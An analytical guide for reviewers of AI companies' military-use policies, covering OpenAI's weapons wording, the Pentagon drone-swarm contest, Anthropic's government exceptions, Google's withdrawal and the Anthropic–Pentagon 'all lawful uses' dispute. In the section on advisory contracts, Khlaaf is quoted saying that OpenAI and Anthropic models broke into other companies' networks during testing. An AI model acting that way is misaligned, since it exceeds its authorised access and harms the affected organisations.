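A reviewer who wants to forbid the attack order might begin with "Do not use our models in any way that contributes to the use of force." This would also forbid the repair manual, a weather forecast for pilots, and perhaps a medical leaflet that helps a soldier return to duty. A narrower draft would forbid the order but allow the manual: "Do not use our models to select targets, or to interpret or carry orders to a weapon."

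The next round of testing should include an officer who says "return to base" to armed drones. The narrower draft forbids this too, although the order makes everyone safer. An exception for orders to stop or withdraw would fix the wording, but the company would then be putting its model on the weapon's control channel, where it would also receive the other orders. Rewording the rule can't settle whether that is acceptable.

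A company that wanted to join the contest could write an equally clear rule in the other direction, such as "You may use our models to pass a person's order to a weapon, but not to choose or change the target." The test can show that two readers would apply this rule the same way, but the decision-maker has to judge whether the company should adopt it.

Reviewers should also check a policy's ordinary words. Shoker says the trial involved OpenAI's open source models, while the policy governs the use of OpenAI's "services". A contractor that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers is arguably not using a service. According to Shoker, OpenAI's spokesperson treated the policy as applying anyway.

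OpenAI has since changed the rule without choosing between the readings. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, keep the same words on weapons but also prohibit national security uses that the company has not reviewed and approved. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions case by case. A contractor in the same position today would need approval on either reading. OpenAI's review would give the contractor a definite answer, but nobody else could work out that answer from the policy's text.

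The contest has continued, and on November 19 the Pentagon announced progress on the orchestrator, which it said "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" (quoted in Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which reading it applied.

### Words that decide cases

OpenAI's red line prohibits using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker argues that the word "direct" needs clarification because of the drone trial. She expects that OpenAI would accept its models as part of an autonomous weapons system and look for a carve-out within it. A language model could direct a weapon, as an officer does by choosing a target, or only carry the order, as a radio does. To test the wording, a drafter can ask readers to compare a model that passes on coordinates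 an officer has read out with one that works out the coordinates from "the truck nearest the bridge". If the readers disagree about whether each model is directing the weapon, the drafter should replace "direct" with the specific acts it covers, such as choosing a target, planning an approach or sending the command to fire.

The adverb "independently" narrows that verb. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the red line and also quotes the contract, under which the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control. If a model steers armed drones while an operator watches a screen and can intervene, the model is directing the drones, so the red line forbids it, but many readers would say that it isn't doing so independently. Other clauses may close this gap, but outsiders can't check, because OpenAI had released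 only snippets of the deal when The Intercept (2026) examined it in March.

The word **"intentionally"** was added to the same contract on March 2, in a clause that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The difficult case is a foreseeable side effect. Suppose an analyst searches a large set of messages for a foreign arms dealer, knowing that most of the messages belong to Americans. She does not intend to monitor them, but the model still processes their messages. Deleting the adverb could make the rule too strict, since a single American name in a foreign file might then breach the contract. A better draft would cover surveillance that the user knows about or should expect, and would specify what happens to Americans' data that turns up anyway. It would also be easier to enforce, because reviewers can see an analyst's searches in the logs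 but can seldom tell why she ran them.

Companies mostly use the word "offensive" to say that their technology isn't. Google described its object-detection software for Project Maven as "non-offensive" in 2018, and Shoker advises readers to be alert whenever a company says that its technology has no offensive or "kinetic" purpose. She regards such statements as either a way to soften criticism or a serious misunderstanding of how people and machines share decisions in war. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work on counter-drone systems with Anduril, a weapons maker, and some OpenAI employees questioned whether the work could stay purely defensive, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder. Software that tracks an incoming drone may also be able to trace it back to its launch site, which the defender might then bomb.

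In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI gave up the categorical line between offence and defence, arguing that the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose and context. That seems correct, and a reviewer who finds "offensive" in a draft should usually try to replace it with a description of the act. Giving up the distinction does make the rule more permissive, though.

**"Human in the loop"** can refer to different people. In its February announcement, OpenAI wrote that cleared OpenAI personnel would be "in the loop", meaning engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems. A quick reader might picture an officer approving each strike. Even when the phrase means the operator, Shoker notes that experts have not agreed on what adequate supervision requires, and that militaries are still developing ways to test for over-reliance on the machine. Under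 OpenAI's principles, reviewers should consider whether a person is only "nominally in the loop".

For a swarm, the two cases might be an operator who studies one proposed target for ten minutes and an operator who receives thirty proposals in that time while also steering the vehicles. Both cases have a human in the loop, so a rule that separates them has to specify who decides, what that person can see, how long they have, and whether they can still stop the attack.

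### Rules that forbid too much

Test cases should include work that the company would be glad to support, since a rule's wording can deter that work by mistake. This mistake is easy to miss because hardly anyone hears about a useful project that a lawyer advised against, whereas a harmful use may be reported in the news.

OpenAI's ban on weapons procurement clearly covers an arms dealer who wants help finding shells. A government auditor who wants to know whether the army overpaid for shells is only reviewing a purchase, but a cautious reader of the rule might refuse to help her too, even though OpenAI says it wants to help auditors. Adding "other than for audit or oversight" would remove the doubt.

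The same problem affects safety research. OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a journalist who asks ChatGPT to rank airstrike targets to see whether it refuses may be breaking the rules. Klyman cites Longpre and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. The developers can suspend accounts that break their policies, which gives outsiders a reason not to test the models for dangerous behaviour.

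Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that researchers often have to guess how a company would interpret its own terms. They single out OpenAI's ban on predicting whether an individual will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Read literally, the ban would also prohibit a criminologist from giving a model a thousand invented profiles to measure whether its predictions are racist, even though her research would document the harm the rule addresses. Restricting the ban to predictions about real people would probably solve this.

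OpenAI says it updates its usage policy partly so that the rules are not "overly restrictive", and its new exceptions are for prohibited uses that would benefit society. Exceptions mainly help those who have the time and contacts to negotiate one.

### Deliberate vagueness or necessary generality

Shoker argues that frontier companies have no coherent policies on military use, and that the policies they do have are vague and change often, which lets leaders preserve "optionality". If a rule can be read two ways, executives can reassure employees with the strict reading and later sign a contract under the loose one, without announcing a policy change.

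She saw several revisions of OpenAI's policy from inside the company, so her view deserves some weight. But she does not describe a meeting or document in which anyone chose vague words for this reason, and a rule can be convenient for executives even if they didn't plan it that way. The frequency of changes is also weak evidence. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026, but many, including one about tweet generators, have nothing to do with the military.

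OpenAI's emails from January 2024 are better evidence. When The Intercept asked whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say. He later wrote that the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions", referring to national security projects. The emails show that OpenAI wanted room to negotiate and said so, but they don't show that it wanted employees or the public to misunderstand the rule.

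Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. She told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy clearly ruled out weapons development and warfare, while the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law", and so seemed to put legality ahead of safety. She said that much military activity is lawful, but that language models invent facts and reproduce biases, and these errors could kill civilians even in a lawful operation.

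Khlaaf's criticism applies more to the work around a strike than to the strike itself. The wording that Felix quoted still prohibited using the technology to injure people or to develop or use weapons, with no exception for lawful violence, so on paper the new policy was still stricter than the law about the strike. But it did not require a model to be accurate enough for supporting work, such as summarising intelligence or planning supplies, where a mistake can also get someone killed. Her criticism became more important in 2026, when OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" as a contract standard.

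The best reply to both critics is that a general-purpose model needs general rules. Nobody drafting a policy in 2021 would have listed voice control of drone swarms, and a policy that bans only listed uses permits any use its drafters didn't foresee. Klyman makes the related point that catch-all bans on illegal content cover risks nobody has listed and adapt as the law changes. OpenAI similarly defended its 2024 wording as clearer and easier to apply.

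That is a good reason to have a broad principle, but not a reason to drop "military and warfare" from the examples beneath it. OpenAI's changelog still describes that revision as making the policies "clearer" and adding guidance for particular services, and does not mention the military.

A reviewer inside a company probably can't establish why a rule is vague, but she can ask how it applies to a real case. If the drafters kept the rule general because they couldn't foresee every use, they should be willing to interpret it when a real use comes up. In the case of the drone trial, OpenAI could have answered Shoker's question with one sentence explaining whether "weapons development" covers the command interface.

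### How other developers word the rule

Klyman's study is the 2024 baseline for comparing these policies. He started with a list of AI developers and looked for binding restrictions in their terms of service, then in the licences for their main models, and then in any separate documents cited there. He found policies from 30 developers, 19 of them American, as of April 2024. He read each policy line by line to build a list of prohibited uses, then went through them all again, marking a use as present only if it appeared in the policy in nearly identical language. The resulting grid compares the 30 developers on 127 prohibited uses.

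All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, and 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation. Only seven explicitly prohibited content related to weapons, and another seven explicitly prohibited content related to surveillance. Anthropic's policy had the most prohibitions, with 69. OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six.

The seven developers with explicit weapons bans were the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Google was not among them. Its AI principles still ruled out weapons in 2024, but they applied only to the company, not to its customers. Klyman's earlier blog version of the study omits Amazon and lists only the other six, and the later paper does not explain the change. Klyman may have reread a borderline clause or consulted another Amazon document.

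Counting prohibitions doesn't show how much each one covers. Klyman's grid records the same "1" for a weapons ban that covers only the finished weapon and for one that covers every component. He also measures how similar two policies are by the share of the 127 uses on which they match, including uses that neither prohibits. Two policies with 20 prohibitions each and none in common would still match on 87 of the 127, or 69%. As with the two readers, a high score may be weak evidence of agreement on the difficult cases.

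The newer comparison by Davidson and colleagues covers five companies' terms as of November 2025. It found that Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit developing or designing weapons, while DeepSeek, Google and xAI do not. The result is the same as in 2024 for the four companies in both studies. The researchers compared the other companies' terms against Anthropic's, which may make Anthropic's look more complete than they are, but this is unlikely to explain why three companies' terms lack a weapons ban.

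Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic also submitted a proposal to the drone contest, despite having a ban, while it was arguing with the Pentagon about its red lines. Anthropic's policy names targeting, fire control and engagement, so the component reading is harder to defend than under OpenAI's shorter text. Without seeing the proposal, one can't tell whether Anthropic offered to do any of these things or expected an exception.

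Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same company if they read different documents. Davidson and colleagues found no weapons rule in DeepSeek's terms, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists military use among the restrictions in DeepSeek's model licence. People who use DeepSeek's app may therefore be under different rules from people who download and run its model. A reviewer who borrows another company's wording should check which document it comes from and who it applies to.

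## Assessing a government customer

About 500 federal, state and local government bodies in the United States use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). *Expanding our partnership with GSA* announced a discount negotiated with the General Services Administration, the federal government's main purchasing agency. Most of these customers probably need no special terms. Anthropic describes a state IT director who used Claude to document old software, which breaks no rule. A reviewer has to assess an agency when it wants to do something that the usage policy forbids to everyone else.

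A government customer may still misuse a model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets and government propaganda offices had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

### Anthropic's five considerations

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page, lists what the company weighs before it loosens the rules for an agency. As the page stood in December 2025, there were five considerations:

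- how well the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authority
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight there is of the agency and its use of AI, including laws, regulations and public commitments

This list is more useful for judging a customer than the four broad values in OpenAI's 2024 evaluation process. But Anthropic does not say how it weighs the five items, whether it would refuse a customer for failing only one, or who decides. Its only example is still foreign intelligence analysis, though its list of bans that remain in force now includes domestic surveillance, which was not in the 2024 announcement.

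The help page also keeps the limit to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that since October 2024 these levels have referred to sets of safeguards rather than models. ASL-2 is the set for models that have not reached a threshold of dangerous capability. ASL-3 adds stronger protections, including tighter security and classifiers that are hard to trick, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who knows that a model is at ASL-2 therefore knows almost nothing about whether it can summarise an intercepted message accurately.

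The ASL-2 limit on exceptions may be out of date. Anthropic put its strongest model under ASL-3 in May 2025, so the limit, read strictly, would exclude its best models from the exceptions. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 lets it tailor terms for governments and does not mention ASL-2. The July 2026 scaling policy still uses the levels to describe current safeguards, but Anthropic no longer uses them to define future ones. A reviewer should ask which model the agency would get and whether the ASL-2 limit still applies.

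An exception to the usage policy changes only the contract. The model may still refuse, in which case the agency will also ask for looser safeguards. A reviewer should find out whether the agency wants an exception, looser safeguards, or both. In its October 2024 notes on planned ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described vetting partners who need adjusted safeguards on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use.

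### An invented case: summarising intercepted messages

This case, including its numbers, is invented. A foreign intelligence agency in a democracy intercepts about 40,000 messages a day from two networks it suspects of smuggling missile parts. Its linguists can read about 3,000 of them. The agency wants Claude to translate every message, summarise it in two sentences and flag those a linguist should read in full.

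An ordinary customer could not do this, because Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications, including through "analysis of previously collected data". An exception for foreign intelligence analysis might allow it, so the reviewer works through the five considerations.

To judge whether the model is suitable, she needs to know how often it gets messages like these wrong. Smugglers use nicknames and slang and may switch languages mid-sentence, and a fluent summary can leave out a "not" or attribute an order to the wrong person. Company staff probably can't read the intercepts, but the agency's linguists could write a few hundred realistic messages and agree on the correct summaries, so that the company and the agency can both test the model on them.

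A model that makes no serious errors in a test of 300 messages could still have a true error rate of about 1% (a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of trials). At 40,000 messages a day, that would be 400 bad summaries daily, so the agency should keep testing on live traffic after the launch.

The flags need a separate test. Suppose 40 of the day's messages matter, and the model flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. The linguists would receive 38 important messages and about 400 unimportant ones, which they could easily read in a day. If they instead read 3,000 messages chosen at random, they would find about three of the 40. The agency presumably does better than random now, but the model would still help the linguists a lot in deciding what to read. A flag alone would be a poor reason to suspect someone, because fewer than one in ten of the flagged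 messages would matter.

On **legal authority**, the agency's lawyers should identify the law that allows the interception and explain in writing why it also allows a machine to read everything. An old law may not clearly allow this. When linguists could read only 3,000 messages, the senders of the other 37,000 had some privacy in practice, and legislators may have relied on that. The reviewer should also ask what happens to messages from the agency's own citizens and whether the police would see any summaries. Anthropic separately forbids using its models to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, and an exception for foreign intelligence would leave that ban in place.

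The best evidence of an agency's **willingness to keep talking** is how it responded the last time something went wrong. A new customer has no such record, so the reviewer can ask for a named official, a schedule of meetings and a list of what the agency will disclose. Disagreement is not a bad sign in itself. According to KnowTechie, which relays a Semafor report, Anthropic's ban on surveillance has frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration agency ICE. An agency that argues about a rule before signing is at least talking, and the reviewer should probably worry more about one that accepts every term and then stops responding.

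The strongest safeguard would be software that limits what officers can ask. If the agency's system sends Claude one message at a time with a fixed instruction, nobody can ask for everything that a particular journalist or a former spouse has written. A chat window connected to the same messages would allow that. The reviewer needs to see the design, the list of people with access and a sample of the logs. A government security certificate can't replace these, because it covers whether the vendor will keep the government's data safe, not whether an officer will misuse it. Anthropic advertises one called FedRAMP High, but it clears a version of Claude only for sensitive unclassified work, and intercepts would normally be classified.

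For **oversight**, the reviewer should look for a court, parliamentary committee or inspector that knows about this use, can read the logs and has criticised the agency before. If an overseer has found nothing wrong in ten years, the agency may be excellent, or the overseer may not be checking. Oversight can also weaken after the company has assessed it. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk to have been inadequate from the start and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further.

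If the tests go well and the agency's answers are good, a reviewer could reasonably recommend a six-month trial on these terms:

| Consideration | What would change the answer | Condition to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | The model fails in one of the dialects, or the agency wants it to score people as well as messages. | A linguist reads the original message before anyone acts on a summary. |
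| Legal authority | Many of the messages turn out to come from the agency's own citizens. | The agency removes citizens' messages first and gives no summaries to the police. |
| Willingness to keep talking | The agency won't share its error rates. | The two sides meet every month, and the agency reports serious errors within ten days. |
| Safeguards | Officers get a chat window. | The instruction stays fixed, and an auditor from outside the unit checks the logs. |
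| Oversight | The government dismisses the inspector or restricts the committee's access. | The overseer receives the terms of the exception, which lapses if the overseer loses access. |

It seems better to set a minimum for each of the five considerations and refuse the exception if the agency falls below any of them. Scoring the considerations and adding them up would be a mistake, because excellent oversight does not improve a model's accuracy in a dialect, and an accurate model in an agency that is accountable to nobody may be worse than an inaccurate one.

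Anthropic's list also doesn't cover what happens to the output afterwards. Suppose the agency shares the flagged messages with the military, which uses them to choose people for drone strikes. Claude would then be part of a targeting process, even though the agency asked only for translation and summaries. Anthropic's ban on weapons use would still apply, but nobody at the company would know to invoke it unless the reviewer had asked who else receives the output.

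She should ask again when the trial ends. When Anthropic introduced the exceptions in 2024, it promised to evaluate its government partnerships and their impacts regularly, but it does not appear to have published any results.

### Google's exit from the drone-swarm contest

Outsiders seldom learn that a company has assessed military work and turned it down. Google may have done so in early 2026, when it left the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest.

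The Pentagon chose Google's proposal to advance in its drone swarm contest, but on February 11, a few weeks after submitting the proposal, Google told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) made this public on April 28, drawing on records and people briefed on the matter. According to the records, there was an internal ethics review before the decision.

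Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson added that the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Google did not mention ethics in either statement. The exit frustrated several Google employees on the project, according to Parameter, a news site that relayed Bloomberg's report.

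Bloomberg reported that the decision "followed" the review, which gives the order of events but not the cause. The reviewers may have objected and persuaded the executives. They may have asked for safeguards that Google did not want to pay for, in which case "resourcing" would be true but incomplete. Or the executives may have already lost interest and found the review convenient. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* attributes the exit to an ethics review that could not approve a direct weapons application. That is plausible, but it is the outlet's inference, and nobody has published the reviewers' reasoning.

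The review probably did matter. Google has the resources to staff a prize contest, it had just been selected, and the employees' frustration suggests that people wanted to do the work. Pressure from a staff petition is a less likely cause than some reports imply. SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* places the exit after hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed an open letter against military work, but that letter dates from late April, more than two months after the exit. Executives may still have remembered 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven and Google let the contract expire.

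The standard the reviewers applied is less clear. Google had deleted weapons from its list of excluded applications a year earlier, so the reviewers had no published ban to cite. They may have used an internal rule or judged the project on its merits. Google has not said who they were, what they objected to, whether they could block the project or only advise against it, or whether any change to the proposal would have satisfied them. It is also unclear why the review ended only after Google had submitted a bid. A company that finishes its review before bidding avoids having to explain a withdrawal to the customer.

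If the review did stop the project, it did so when Google had only a few weeks of work and a chance at a prize to lose. Eleven weeks later, Google confirmed a much larger agreement to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks, over the objections of more than 580 employees. The Next Web interprets this as Google distinguishing between selling general access to a model and building a particular weapon. Reviewers may find it easier to object to a particular weapon, because they can describe what it will do, whereas a general-purpose model on a classified network has no single use to assess. Whether the same people reviewed both deals is unknown.

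Google's exit did not stop the contest either, since xAI and Palantir had also advanced. That is a weak argument against the review, because the reviewers had to decide only what Google would do.

If Google left on ethical grounds but recorded the reason as "resourcing", its reviewers cannot cite the decision as a precedent when they see a similar proposal. Discretion was understandable if Google wanted more business from the Pentagon. But it could still have told its reviewers the real reason even if it gave the Pentagon a more tactful one, and perhaps it did.

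### Advising the customer and assessing it

While Google was reviewing the drone project, it also had a contract to advise the Pentagon. So did Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, under July 2025 agreements that The Intercept obtained. A company in this position has a conflict of interest because it is assessing a customer while helping that customer make plans.

The advisory work goes well beyond technical support. The four companies agreed to give strategy advice, with the stated aim of helping the technology "meet the warfighter's needs". They also agreed to provide briefings, tabletop exercises (in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation) and sessions to forecast the risks of their own products. Google's further duties included seminars on "responsible AI" and briefings on how America's adversaries use AI.

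The contracts justify the forecasting by describing the labs as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next, which could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. This reasoning has some merit. A lab's staff can test a model months before outsiders see it, and a military that first hears of a dangerous ability on release day has lost that time.

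Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who criticised the company's 2024 policy change, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group. She told The Intercept that the claim about the labs' expertise is dubious. She doubts that the labs are fit to help build guardrails because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during testing. In her view, the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She wants independent assessors to do this work. She said that letting the labs report on their own products is a conflict of interest, and that letting them settle questions of risk when lives are at stake is a "subversion of democratic processes".

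Her point about self-interest is hard to answer. A vendor that briefs the military on how its adversaries are using AI is also describing the need for its own product, even if the briefing is accurate. Her complaint about thin evidence is harder to check here because none of the forecasts delivered under these contracts is public. Under the published terms, the companies supply information and advice but do not decide which risks to accept. That distinction matters less if nobody at the Pentagon can check what they say.

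The same conflict affects the reviewer inside the company. For example, a policy researcher might spend the spring running exercises with the agency in the invented case and suggest that Claude could summarise its intercepts. If the agency asked for an exception in the autumn and the company asked her to assess it, she would know the agency better than any of her colleagues, but she would be judging her own idea.

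The contract can also distort one of Anthropic's five considerations, the agency's willingness to keep talking. An agency whose contract schedules regular briefings and exercises will appear very willing, but those meetings are about how to use more AI. The company would learn little from them about how the agency would react if told to stop doing something.

The released documents do not show whether any of the companies had different people advise the Pentagon and review its requests. The simplest precaution is to give the assessment to someone who has not advised the customer and let the adviser answer factual questions. That may be difficult if only a few employees hold security clearances. In that case, the written assessment should at least disclose who has advised the agency, on what, and how much the company's contracts with it are worth.

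## Choosing between company limits and all lawful uses

When an agency asks a company to allow one use that the company's policy forbids, a reviewer can assess that use and that agency. A government that asks for "all lawful uses" wants the company to drop its own rules and rely on the law. The company can agree, or keep some limits and risk losing the government as a customer.

The choice matters only for lawful uses that the company would refuse. The law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so a company ban on them would add little to the contract. A reviewer can begin by listing the lawful uses that the company wants to refuse. If she can't think of any, the company gives up little by accepting all lawful uses. In its talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to refuse two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

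### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the lawsuits that followed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the main events, nearly all of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In 2024 Anthropic had said publicly that its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to government customers, so either the private terms had changed or Anthropic didn't count the permitted offensive operations as malicious. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place, but only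 as contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used its models.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

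On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He titled one section "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael would have needed an exception to the department's rule to accept Anthropic's terms.

A second quarrel made things worse after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court file identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told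 the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

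Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

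### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The cases have gone in opposite directions.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement law) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
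| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the designation | April 8: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld it, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. Her best evidence was Michael's four-page memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the government had backed away from its first technical argument, that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds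 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well as the designation.

In April, the D.C. Circuit signalled its view by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

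Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law covers deception and sabotage, and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts could rule differently on the statutes without contradicting each other because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted, and a higher court will probably have to resolve that disagreement.

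Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, but it is unclear whether it has. The government had already appealed her March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

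Neither court decided whether a company should accept all lawful uses. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendor, and nobody in the litigation seems to dispute that. A reviewer can therefore assume that her company may refuse that term and that the Pentagon may then buy elsewhere. As long as the September ruling stands, the Pentagon may also label the company a security risk.

### The case for accepting the law as the limit

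The Pentagon's main argument is that Americans elect the president and Congress, who decide how the military may fight, and can vote them out, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Trump and Hegseth added insults, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, reject the Pentagon's standard but acknowledge its appeal, noting that governments have legal duties to protect their citizens' rights, while companies exist to make money for shareholders.

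There is also a practical argument that officers need to know in advance what their tools will do, and would struggle if each supplier had its own list of forbidden missions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), where he objects to the uncertainty that arises when an important vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

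Sam Altman has taken a similar position for OpenAI, holding that a company does not make operational decisions. Amodei agrees, writing that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. They disagree about whether a limit written in advance counts as an operational decision. Such a limit seems closer to a condition of sale. A manufacturer that certifies a lorry for ten tonnes limits what an officer can load without taking command of the convoy.

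The comparison fails if the officer can phone the manufacturer for permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed a similar arrangement in December, in which the Pentagon would call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic sought a role in approving operations. But if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon had a fair complaint, because Anthropic would have been deciding whether a mission could go ahead. Reviewers drafting a red line should avoid exceptions that the company has to grant during an operation.

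The Pentagon also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had banned. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would not have restricted the Pentagon in practice.

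Shoker suggests three possible reasons the Pentagon fought so hard: the two sides misunderstood each other, the Pentagon feared that conceding would weaken its authority in later disagreements, or they differed over how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs. The second explanation fits best with Hegseth's complaints about a "veto", which he made both in the private meeting and in his public post. It also makes the dispute look less irrational, because the Pentagon wanted to remain free to change its plans and Anthropic wanted protection in case it did.

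### The case for adding the company's own limits

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, and until recently nobody had enough staff to combine millions of them. A capable model could automatically assemble them into a picture of any person's life.

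Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei said that some of it is legal. Both statements could be true if the Pentagon doesn't count the analysis of purchased data as surveillance. A reviewer can avoid this ambiguity by asking about a specific act, for example, "May the model combine purchased location data about Americans who are not suspected of anything?"

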